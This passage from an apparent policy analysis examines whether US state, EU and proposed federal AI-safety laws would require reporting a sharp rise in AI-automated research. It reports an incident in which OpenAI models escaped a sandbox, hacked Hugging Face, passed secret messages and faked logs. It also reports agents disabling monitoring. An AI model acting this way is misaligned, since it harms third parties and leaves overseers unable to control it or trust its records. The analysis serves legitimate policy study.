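The hypothetical developer is large enough that both reporting requirements apply to it. But nobody has stolen its model, nobody is hurt, and the model has not deceived anyone, so none of the four kinds of incident has occurred and nothing is due by day 15.

The definition of catastrophic risk also fits poorly, because speeding up research is not one of the three things a model must do. Most of the harms feared from a destabilizing lead also fail at least one of the other conditions. If the developer used its lead to ruin its competitors and wiped $500 billion off their market value, the rule about shares would exclude the loss. If a rival state bombed one of the developer's data centres for fear of falling behind and killed 100 people, the attack would be a single incident with enough deaths, but the model would have done none of the three things. If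 the US government lawfully used the model to gain a decisive advantage over another country, the exclusion for federal activity would apply.

The definition also leaves out an obedient model that makes its owner very powerful, because people oversee what it does. The definition works for accidents and for misuse by criminals and terrorists, but it was not meant to measure the balance of power.

### Readings that might bring it in

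The developer could still decide to include the doubling in its next summary, most easily on the grounds that it raises the risk of losing control of a model. If AI does most of the research and does it twice as fast, people have less time to check each step, and a model might more easily evade its developer's control. OpenAI already classes self-improvement as a form of loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework, so its assessment might well discuss the doubling. But a company that thought its model was reliable could conclude that the risk had not changed.

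More broadly, using today's model to build its successor is a form of internal use. If the successor could foreseeably help someone make a biological weapon, that risk arguably results from the internal use, and the developer should include it in its assessment. The act somewhat supports a generous reading, because the California Legislature told courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. These include helping the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. But a court could hardly use that instruction to add a fifth kind of incident to the four that the act lists.

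Automated research is most likely to be reported to Cal OES as an incident if an AI agent evades oversight. An agent that hid its changes to a training run from the company's monitors could meet the fourth definition even if it had harmed nobody. The report would then describe the deception, but it wouldn't have to include how much of the company's research such agents were doing, or how fast.

Cal OES can't rely on being notified under any of these readings. The developer chooses which one to follow, and an official who received a summary that left out the doubling would have no way of knowing it was missing. A developer that did include it could omit the rate and write that it had assessed the risks of faster research and found them very low, much as Anthropic argued in its February risk report.

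### The attack on Hugging Face

The law had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems and put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the open internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models escaped through an unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

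In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) adds details from later investigations. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they left one another secret messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

IFP states that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. For California, the text clearly supports this for three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, which rules out the first and third. The second requires a catastrophe. The models had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three behaviors on the law's list, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

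The fourth kind is harder to rule out. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions and found it uncertain whether each was met. They could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every means available to solve the task, because public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The faked logs, which came to light in late August, make it much easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI.

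The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox and, as far as anyone has said, did not intend the agents to falsify their logs or attack a real company.

The remaining condition is that the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest to satisfy, since almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences, and a break-in with limited damage falls far short of mass injury. But hundreds of agents had just shown that they would do two of the things the law associates with catastrophe for a test score, so a cautious lawyer could have advised OpenAI to file. IFP's claim therefore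 fairly describes how the law has worked, but it is more certain than the text justifies.

Cal OES agreed with IFP about the outcome. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He spoke before the late-August findings about the logs. The office did not publicly change its position afterwards, and told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

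If OpenAI had filed a report, the public would not have seen it. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face announced a breach and OpenAI then chose to explain it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

California eventually got more information through an investigation by Attorney General Rob Bonta, who served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports from the complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. That is about three times the 27 it had publicly disclosed, even though California had a law on reporting AI incidents that year.

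OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the complaint also cites an early October disclosure by OpenAI that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did that by deception during ordinary work, it would fit the fourth kind of incident better than the Hugging Face attack did, because no evaluation would be involved.

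### Who can read the reports

On its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, Cal OES invites developers to submit incident reports and summaries to an online portal that it opened through the state's cybersecurity centre. Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports. The law does not require it to evaluate the summaries and gives it no power to halt work because of their contents.

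All of these reports are exempt from California's public records law. However, Cal OES or the Attorney General may share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

The summaries about internal use are not on that list, and Cal OES must restrict access to them to personnel with a specific need to know. Someone at CAISI might qualify, but the law doesn't say so, and a careful official might refuse to send anything without clearer authority. This is unfortunate because the summaries are the documents most likely to mention automated research, and federal agencies have far more expertise in judging what it means for national security. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing for the same reason, and give surprising developments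 in AI research as an example of what states should share.

Federal arrangements could also reduce how much information California receives. Cal OES may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least about as strict, even if it doesn't require them to send anything to California. Developers would still have to send summaries, because a different section requires those. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A contract that required secrecy about a model might keep that model out of the summaries too.

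From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. If few events count as incidents, the report will contain little. There is no equivalent report on the summaries, so the public may never learn how many companies have sent one or whether any summary mentioned the pace of research.

### Fines, and the force of a company's own words

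A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. Violations include failing to send a required document, failing to report an incident, and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The maximum was $10 million before the late amendments. The fine is unlikely to matter much to a company the size of Anthropic, though the publicity might.

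A developer can also be liable for breaking its own framework, which gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. If a company's framework included a promise to tell the government when it crossed an automation threshold, the Attorney General could sue it for failing to do so.

A company can get around this duty in two ways. The duty applies only to the framework that the company publishes under SB 53, so the company can put its more ambitious promises elsewhere. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that expected to cross its threshold could raise the threshold first and publish the justification up to 30 days later.

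The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of not following its own framework. In February, the group said that OpenAI had released a model with high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that the framework required (Fortune, 2026). In September, it claimed that OpenAI had not published risk assessments, including for loss of control, that it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders could make both claims because they concerned released models and public promises. They would have had much more trouble noticing a missing assessment of a model they didn't know existed.

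When Bonta sued OpenAI, he relied on the state's general law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law. Neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions a claim under SB 53.

### Protection for employees

Since outsiders can't see internal use, an employee may be the only person who can point out a missing report. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

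The whistleblower protections are fairly strong for employees who qualify. A developer cannot use a contract to keep a covered employee quiet. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the concerns with directors and officers every quarter.

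But the engineer who first notices that research is going twice as fast may not be a covered employee, since her job is to train models. The late amendments removed protection for contractors. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but doubling the pace of research is not a violation. The clearest case for protection would be a safety team member who knew that the company had assessed the doubling as a catastrophic risk and then left it out of the summary.

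### Was a light law the right choice?

California passed SB 53, a transparency law, after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. That bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and other business groups wanted further changes.

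The argument for a light law is that a state that imposes detailed safety rules too early may lock in the wrong ones, while a state that waits for proof of danger may act too late. Disclosure lets it collect evidence in the meantime. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 on the grounds that companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose enough for it to check their claims. Brookings similarly presents disclosure as the groundwork for later policy. There was also a political argument for a light law, since Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing the stricter SB 1047.

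Critics reply that the state can verify little from what it receives. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides for disclosure of intentions, but that safety requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the expert report behind SB 53, told CalMatters before the law took effect that its impact would depend heavily on enforcement and the resources of the agencies involved. By August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, was saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

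Wiener has defended SB 53 as meaningful while arguing that the veto of SB 1047 was a mistake. He believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It is less obvious that it would have covered a doubled pace of research, since it also mainly addressed mass casualties and damage to infrastructure.

The critics are right about verification, but California could close the gap on automated research without audits or a shutdown switch. The case for gathering evidence before deciding on rules is also a good reason to ask about the pace of research now, while the answer is still uncertain. California already has the portal, the confidentiality rules and a regular date for the summaries. Requiring the summaries to include the current rate of progress, and AI's share in it, would fit the light approach the sponsors wanted.

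An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their risk assessments for internal models, but late amendments replaced this with the confidential summaries. Newsom's office says that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions of who must comply. The Legislature would have to act on its own initiative to change what companies report.

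In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors wrote that California would need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating its own research.

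## What do New York and the European Union require?

New York's law is so similar to California's that the hypothetical developer would have nearly the same obligations under both. The main difference is that a New York office can write new reporting rules without waiting for the legislature. EU law addresses automated AI research more directly. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must test whether their models can automate AI research, and must describe how they use models to build other models. But it is unclear whether either requirement applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

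### New York's 72 hours

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed the final version, which brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it would not require a developer that discovered a doubling in December 2026 to report anything to New York.

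The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers developers of the same size as SB 53 does and defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in almost the same words. It also covers internal deployment, and large developers must provide the same summaries every three months as in California. But, as in California, a doubling of the pace of research does not count as an incident.

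Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which may be before it has finished investigating.

New York also handles the summaries better. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to inform Cal OES. The New York office may share the summaries with other government bodies, so an official who read about a doubling could send the summary to CAISI. California's law does not clearly allow such sharing.

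The most useful provision may be the office's power to make rules, which lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples are modest, such as information about what happened after an incident, but the list is open-ended. A rule requiring a quarterly figure for the pace of research seems to fit the wording, though a developer might argue in court that the act is about catastrophic risk, not the pace of research. A separate bill, introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026, would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and have the office review them every year.

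The act is weaker than SB 53 in two ways. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A model built in San Francisco and used on servers in Texas could fall outside the act, though giving a few researchers in Manhattan access would probably bring it in. The act also has no protections for whistleblowers, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out.

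From January 2027, the hypothetical developer would therefore not have to report the doubling within 72 hours. Its next summary, up to three months later, would have to mention the doubling only if the developer had assessed it as a catastrophic risk.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

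The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses the same definitions. A developer must report a critical safety incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours. A large developer must also send summaries about internal use to the agency every three months. The hypothetical case would have the same result as in New York.

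Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material failure to comply. The duty to send summaries is in the same section of the act as the audit, so the auditor should be able to check whether the company summarised every assessment it made. Neither California nor New York provides for such a check. But if the company had never assessed the doubling, the auditor might find nothing missing.

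### The EU's notice about computing power

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the three American states.

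Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. This is a threshold notice, but the threshold is based on the computing power used in training, not on what the model can do or how the company uses it. The hypothetical developer's model would have passed 10^25 operations during training, before day 0. If the developer later found that the model had doubled the pace of research, Article 52 would not require a second notice.

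### The Code of Practice and automated research

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how developers can comply with these rules. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign. It must still comply with the Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information.

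Appendix 1.3.1 of the Code lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories must evaluate whether models covered by the Act have these capabilities. None of the three state laws mentions automated research.

The Code has no automation threshold. Signatories define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code treats automated research as a possible cause of these risks, so a company could find its model was very good at research and still rate the overall risk as low because the model followed instructions and was secure. As under SB 53, a destabilizing lead fits none of the categories well.

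Signatories give the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a Model Report. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes both requirements. The answers would show officials whether a company had AI working on its next model and whether it planned to expand that work, but the company wouldn't have to include the rate of progress or the share of the work done by AI.

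The Code also requires reports of serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the harm:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

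The attack on Hugging Face looks much more like a reportable event under this list than under SB 53, because the list includes serious breaches even if nobody is hurt. But the attack happened in July, a few weeks before the Commission could enforce the rules. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A doubling of the pace of research, without a breach or harm, would not be a serious incident under the Code either.

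### Does the AI Act reach a model used only inside the company?

For the hypothetical developer, nearly everything depends on whether the Act covers the model. If it doesn't, the AI Office has no right to a Model Report about it.

The difficulty comes from Article 2, which sets out what the Act covers. It distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model combined with the software and tools it needs. The Act applies when a company places a system on the EU market or "puts it into service", but for general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market. A company could argue that a model it keeps to itself has not been placed on the market.

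Pistillo regards the question as open but finds more in the text to support coverage than one might expect. The most persuasive argument has three steps:

1. Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". Nothing in the definition requires an outside customer.
2. A model can't do much research alone. It needs access to the company's code, computing power and other tools, so the company has to build it into a system.
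3. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, states that if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

On this reading, the Act covers the model even though nobody outside the company has used it. The Commission's guidelines give this some support, since they list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. The Act's purpose is another argument for this reading, because if the Act covers internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, the EU would be regulating a company's weaker internal tools and exempting its most powerful ones.

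The argument against coverage begins with Article 2, which uses "putting into service" for systems but not for models, an omission that could have been deliberate. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. And the argument for coverage depends heavily on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override the law's articles.

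Recital 97 also contains an exception to the duties for models. They should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that don't affect people's rights. A model that designs the company's next commercial product seems essential to providing it, but this is less clear for a model whose successor will also stay inside the company. However, the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so the exception is a weak defence for a frontier developer.

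### Is automated AI research "scientific research"?

A company could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems built specifically for scientific research and development and used for that "sole purpose". An AI built to do AI research might seem to qualify.

Pistillo thinks the exemption is much narrower. The word "sole" rules out the exemption for a general-purpose model that also writes marketing copy or answers legal questions. The Act also distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, without defining either. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction based on the scale and purpose of the work. Training a small model to misbehave so researchers can study it under controlled conditions would be scientific research. Using AI to get more work out of the company's chips or to improve its training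 methods would be product research, and the Act would apply.

Pistillo acknowledges problems with this test. Scale is a poor guide to what counts as science, because some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. Purpose can also change. An AI system might discover a new way for models to learn, and that discovery, though unpublished, might become the basis of the next commercial model two years later. The EU's data protection law also counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research, so a company could cite it as a precedent for a wider exemption.

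Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development that a company does on a model before putting it into service. Pistillo argues that this exempts work done on a model, not work the model does once it is in use. Automated research involves both. The hypothetical developer's current model would be in service, and therefore potentially covered, while the successor it was building would still be in development and exempt.

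Location could decide the matter before a court reached these questions, because the Act applies only if there is some connection with the EU, such as staff there who use the system or its output. A company whose research team in Paris used the model or its findings would have trouble denying a connection. A company that kept the model and everything it produced in California would have a much better case for denying one, though it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

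Whether the developer plans to release the model also matters. The Code requires developers to assess covered models throughout their life, including before they reach the market. If the hypothetical developer intends to sell its model in Europe, the AI Office has a good claim to information about it eventually. The developer's duties are far less certain if it uses the model only internally, as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed doing with future models.

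### The result for the hypothetical developer

If the Act does not cover the model, the doubling creates no obligations to the EU for the developer. If it does, the AI Office should receive a Model Report that evaluates the model's ability to automate research. The developer would have to update an existing report only if it thought the doubling had materially changed its earlier conclusions about safety.

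Kwon and Casper argue that the Act probably covers most internal models through Recital 97. They also argue that, even so, the AI Office would mainly see a company's general safety framework, because the Code requires Model Reports only for models placed on the market. These claims are hard to reconcile. If Recital 97 treats an internal model as placed on the market, the company would seem to owe a Model Report for it too. A company that wanted to avoid writing one could still argue that none is required, until the Commission or a court rejected that argument.

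### Gaps on both sides of the Atlantic

Uncertain scope is one of three problems Kwon and Casper find when they compare EU law with the laws of California and New York and a bill in the US Congress. The state laws are clearer than the EU's about covering internal use. But they require a company to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and they don't define "extensively".

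Another problem is that internal models change continuously. A company must keep a commercial product fairly stable for customers, but it can retrain an internal model every day and give it new tools at any time. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then modifies daily in February. By March the model may be able to do much more, though no single change was large enough to count as material. The states address this by requiring summaries every three months. The EU requires a new report when capabilities change materially, which could be sooner, but the company decides what counts as material.

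That is a particular difficulty for automated research, because the pace of progress could easily double through many small improvements, as AI takes over one task after another, without any change that a company would recognise as an event. A fixed date is more reliable in that situation, but the EU's questions are better than the states'. A law that combined the two, by requiring companies to answer questions about AI's part in research every three months, would give a government more information than either set of rules does now.

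The last problem Kwon and Casper identify is that regulators often need some information before they can know they are entitled to more. Customers, researchers and journalists can all examine a public model, but an official may not know that an internal one exists. New York and Illinois partly address this by requiring large developers to register. A developer has to list its offices, major owners and contact people, but not its models, so officials would learn from the register who might have something to report, but not what it is.

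### Enforcement since August

As scheduled, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the requirements for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. These delays don't affect the notice about computing power or the duties of frontier developers.

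The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, so the Commission can threaten much larger fines than the states, whose maximum fines are between $1 million and $3 million per violation. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff days before enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

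The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after further reports about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Regnier also said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic.

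The AI Office's power to request information may prove more useful than any of the regular reports. Anthropic told investors in November that its rate of progress had doubled, which gives the Office an obvious reason to ask for the figures behind that statement, at least for models the Act covers. The Office would have no such reason to ask the hypothetical developer, which has told nobody about its progress.

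## What would the bills and blueprints in Washington add?

The US government has tried compulsory reporting once. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 computing operations. They also had to share the results of their safety tests and explain how they protected the model's weights. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. The department proposed in September 2024 to collect the reports every quarter, but it had not finished that rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Because the duty depended on the size of a training run, the hypothetical developer would have reported its model well before day 0, but the order would not have required it to report whether the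 model was speeding up research.

Members of Congress have since proposed putting reporting into law, so that a president could not cancel it alone. Two bills from June 2026 mention automated AI research by name, but the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, does not. The most detailed proposal on the subject is an advocacy group's blueprint.

### A trigger for automated research

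Of the bills, H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), comes closest to requiring a threshold notice. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers it covers. A covered developer would have seven days to report any of several events or capabilities, including theft of a model's weights, attempts by a model to escape human oversight, and dangerous skill at hacking or weapons development.

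The list has a separate item for automated research. A developer must report evidence that a covered model, "when unprompted", has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" the research, development, evaluation, engineering or improvement of advanced AI. This includes speed-ups that could greatly shorten the time needed to develop more capable systems. The requirement applies only if the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that such developments could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

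This goes well beyond the state laws. It requires no deaths or loss of control, and it covers acceleration as well as full automation, so it could apply before AI had replaced a developer's staff. "National security" also fits the danger of a destabilizing lead much better than the state laws' threshold of a single incident with more than 50 deaths.

### "When unprompted"

The word "unprompted" could undo most of this. Agents that do research at AI companies do it because someone told them to. If "unprompted" means that nobody asked for the work, the hypothetical developer would not have to report its model's successful research, because it ordered that research. The clause would then cover only a model that started improving AI on its own initiative. That would be alarming, but it is closer to a loss of control, and the item on escaping oversight might already cover it.

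The word could be read more generously as describing how much guidance the model needs. If a manager tells a model only to make training cheaper, and the model chooses the experiments, writes the code and interprets the results, it has done everything after that one instruction unprompted. Much of the work that Anthropic says Claude "led" would fit this description.

Even the generous reading might not cover a doubling in the pace of research. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI helping human researchers, who prompt it all day. A company could double its pace this way without any model doing much on its own.

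The drafters may have meant something else, such as excluding abilities that testers coax out of a model with special prompts. But they wrote a detailed exclusion of that kind into the item on escaping oversight, and they could have repeated it for automated research if they had wanted it there.

The literal reading leaves the developer with a problem, because the clause depends on what a model has shown it can do, which may be very different from how the company normally uses it. An agent sent to fix a bug might spot a cheaper way to train models and test the idea without being asked. One clear case like that could be enough evidence, and in a company running thousands of agents it will probably happen eventually. Someone would still have to spot it and recognise its importance. The resulting notice would describe what one agent did, and might give little information about the pace of the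 whole company.

The Secretary could fix much of this without going back to Congress. The bill calls for guidelines within 180 days of becoming law, directs the Secretary to avoid unnecessary ambiguity, and allows reportable capabilities to be added by regulation. One such regulation could add automated research that a developer has ordered. Deleting the two words before the bill passes would be simpler.

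### What the developer has to believe

The condition about security and safety is easier to meet. It covers developments that "could" have serious implications, and the implications don't have to be bad. If a US company pulled two years ahead of every Chinese rival, many officials in Washington would be delighted, but the lead would still matter to national security.

The duty depends partly on what the company believes, so the bill would bind the companies that have been most open about the danger more tightly than the others. An executive who sincerely saw the doubling as only a commercial success could argue that the company never held the belief the bill describes. Anthropic would struggle to argue this, because it tests for automated research on the grounds that fast progress might threaten international security. The argument would be easier for a company whose safety framework never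 mentions the subject, and Meta's and xAI's frameworks did not mention it in 2025.

An objective test, like the one that starts New York's 72-hour clock, would avoid this.

### The notice and what follows it

If the doubling satisfied both conditions, the hypothetical developer's report would be due by day 7. It would have to describe the capability, when the company discovered it, and any known or suspected implications for security or safety. A developer that doesn't yet have all the facts must report what it knows and send updates later. The required contents don't include the rate of progress or AI's share of the work, but the Secretary could add them.

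The Secretary must then inform ten members of Congress: the Speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader, the minority leaders of both chambers, and the chairs of six committees. The deadline is 48 hours if the report presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and apparently 30 days otherwise. The 30-day rule seems to contain a drafting error. It applies to reports "submitted under paragraph (2)", which in that part of the bill covers updates to earlier reports. Taken literally, the Secretary would not have to tell Congress about a first report unless it presented an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and a doubled pace of research might well not qualify. The drafters probably meant the list of reportable events, which is also in a paragraph (2), one subsection earlier.

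The maximum penalty is $2 million for each day a violation continues. A developer that withheld a required report for 90 days could face up to $180 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Secretary could also subpoena records and staff to check whether a report was missing. In return, the bill limits how governments may use the reports against the companies that send them.

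The duty could also miss models that are deployed only internally, because it applies only to models that the Secretary has designated. If the Commerce Department sets general thresholds, an unreleased model that meets them should be covered automatically. But if the department designates models one at a time, it can't cover an unreleased model that it doesn't know about.

### A clause for military suppliers

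Three weeks before Moran's bill, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). Most of it concerns how the Defense Department may use AI, but one section would add a reporting clause to the department's contracts with its suppliers of frontier models, including contracts already in force.

A supplier would have to report "materially concerning model behavior", such as automated research "toward increasingly powerful artificial systems". It would have seven days from discovering behaviour that the department's guidance specifies, or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. The words "when unprompted" do not appear, and the reasonable-person test is objective.

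The clause covers any model the supplier develops, even one it has not sold to the department. It would therefore cover an unreleased model in internal use, as long as the developer sold the military some other frontier model. If the hypothetical developer is such a supplier, it would probably have to report the doubling by day 7. A company that refuses military work, or that the department refuses to buy from, would not have to report anything under this clause.

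Suppliers don't have to report behaviour they already disclosed to the department. This avoids duplicate reports but creates a loophole. A company could tell the department in the spring that AI was doing more and more of its research, then argue in the autumn that the doubling was not new. The examples also end with "other behavior that poses a significant risk" to national security or to the department, so a lawyer could argue that automated research must also pose such a risk to be reportable.

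Reports would go to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, then to offices including Cyber Command and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center. The congressional Armed Services committees would hear within another seven days. The defense offices could judge what a sudden lead in AI means far better than California's emergency services office could. But the military would hear first, which is a problem if the worry is that a state will use a developer's lead against its rivals, because the military is the part of the state most likely to do so.

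### The Great American AI Act draft

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft in early June. It was 269 pages long and also dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research funding, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

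The draft would have required developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, the same deadline as in California. CAISI would also have had to set up a channel through which large developers could report catastrophic risks from internal use, but the draft gave no schedule for these reports and did not clearly require anyone to send one. The whole reporting section would have expired three years after becoming law. Since large developers would have had up to a year to publish their frameworks, the framework requirement might have been in force for only two years.

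One provision came close to covering automated research. It would have required CAISI to monitor trends in AI progress in the United States and among its competitors, and to compare their progress towards "key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence". Officials would need to do this work to spot a destabilizing lead, but neither kind of report would have had to include the figures CAISI needed for it.

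### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the part of the draft about frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each frontier model it releases.
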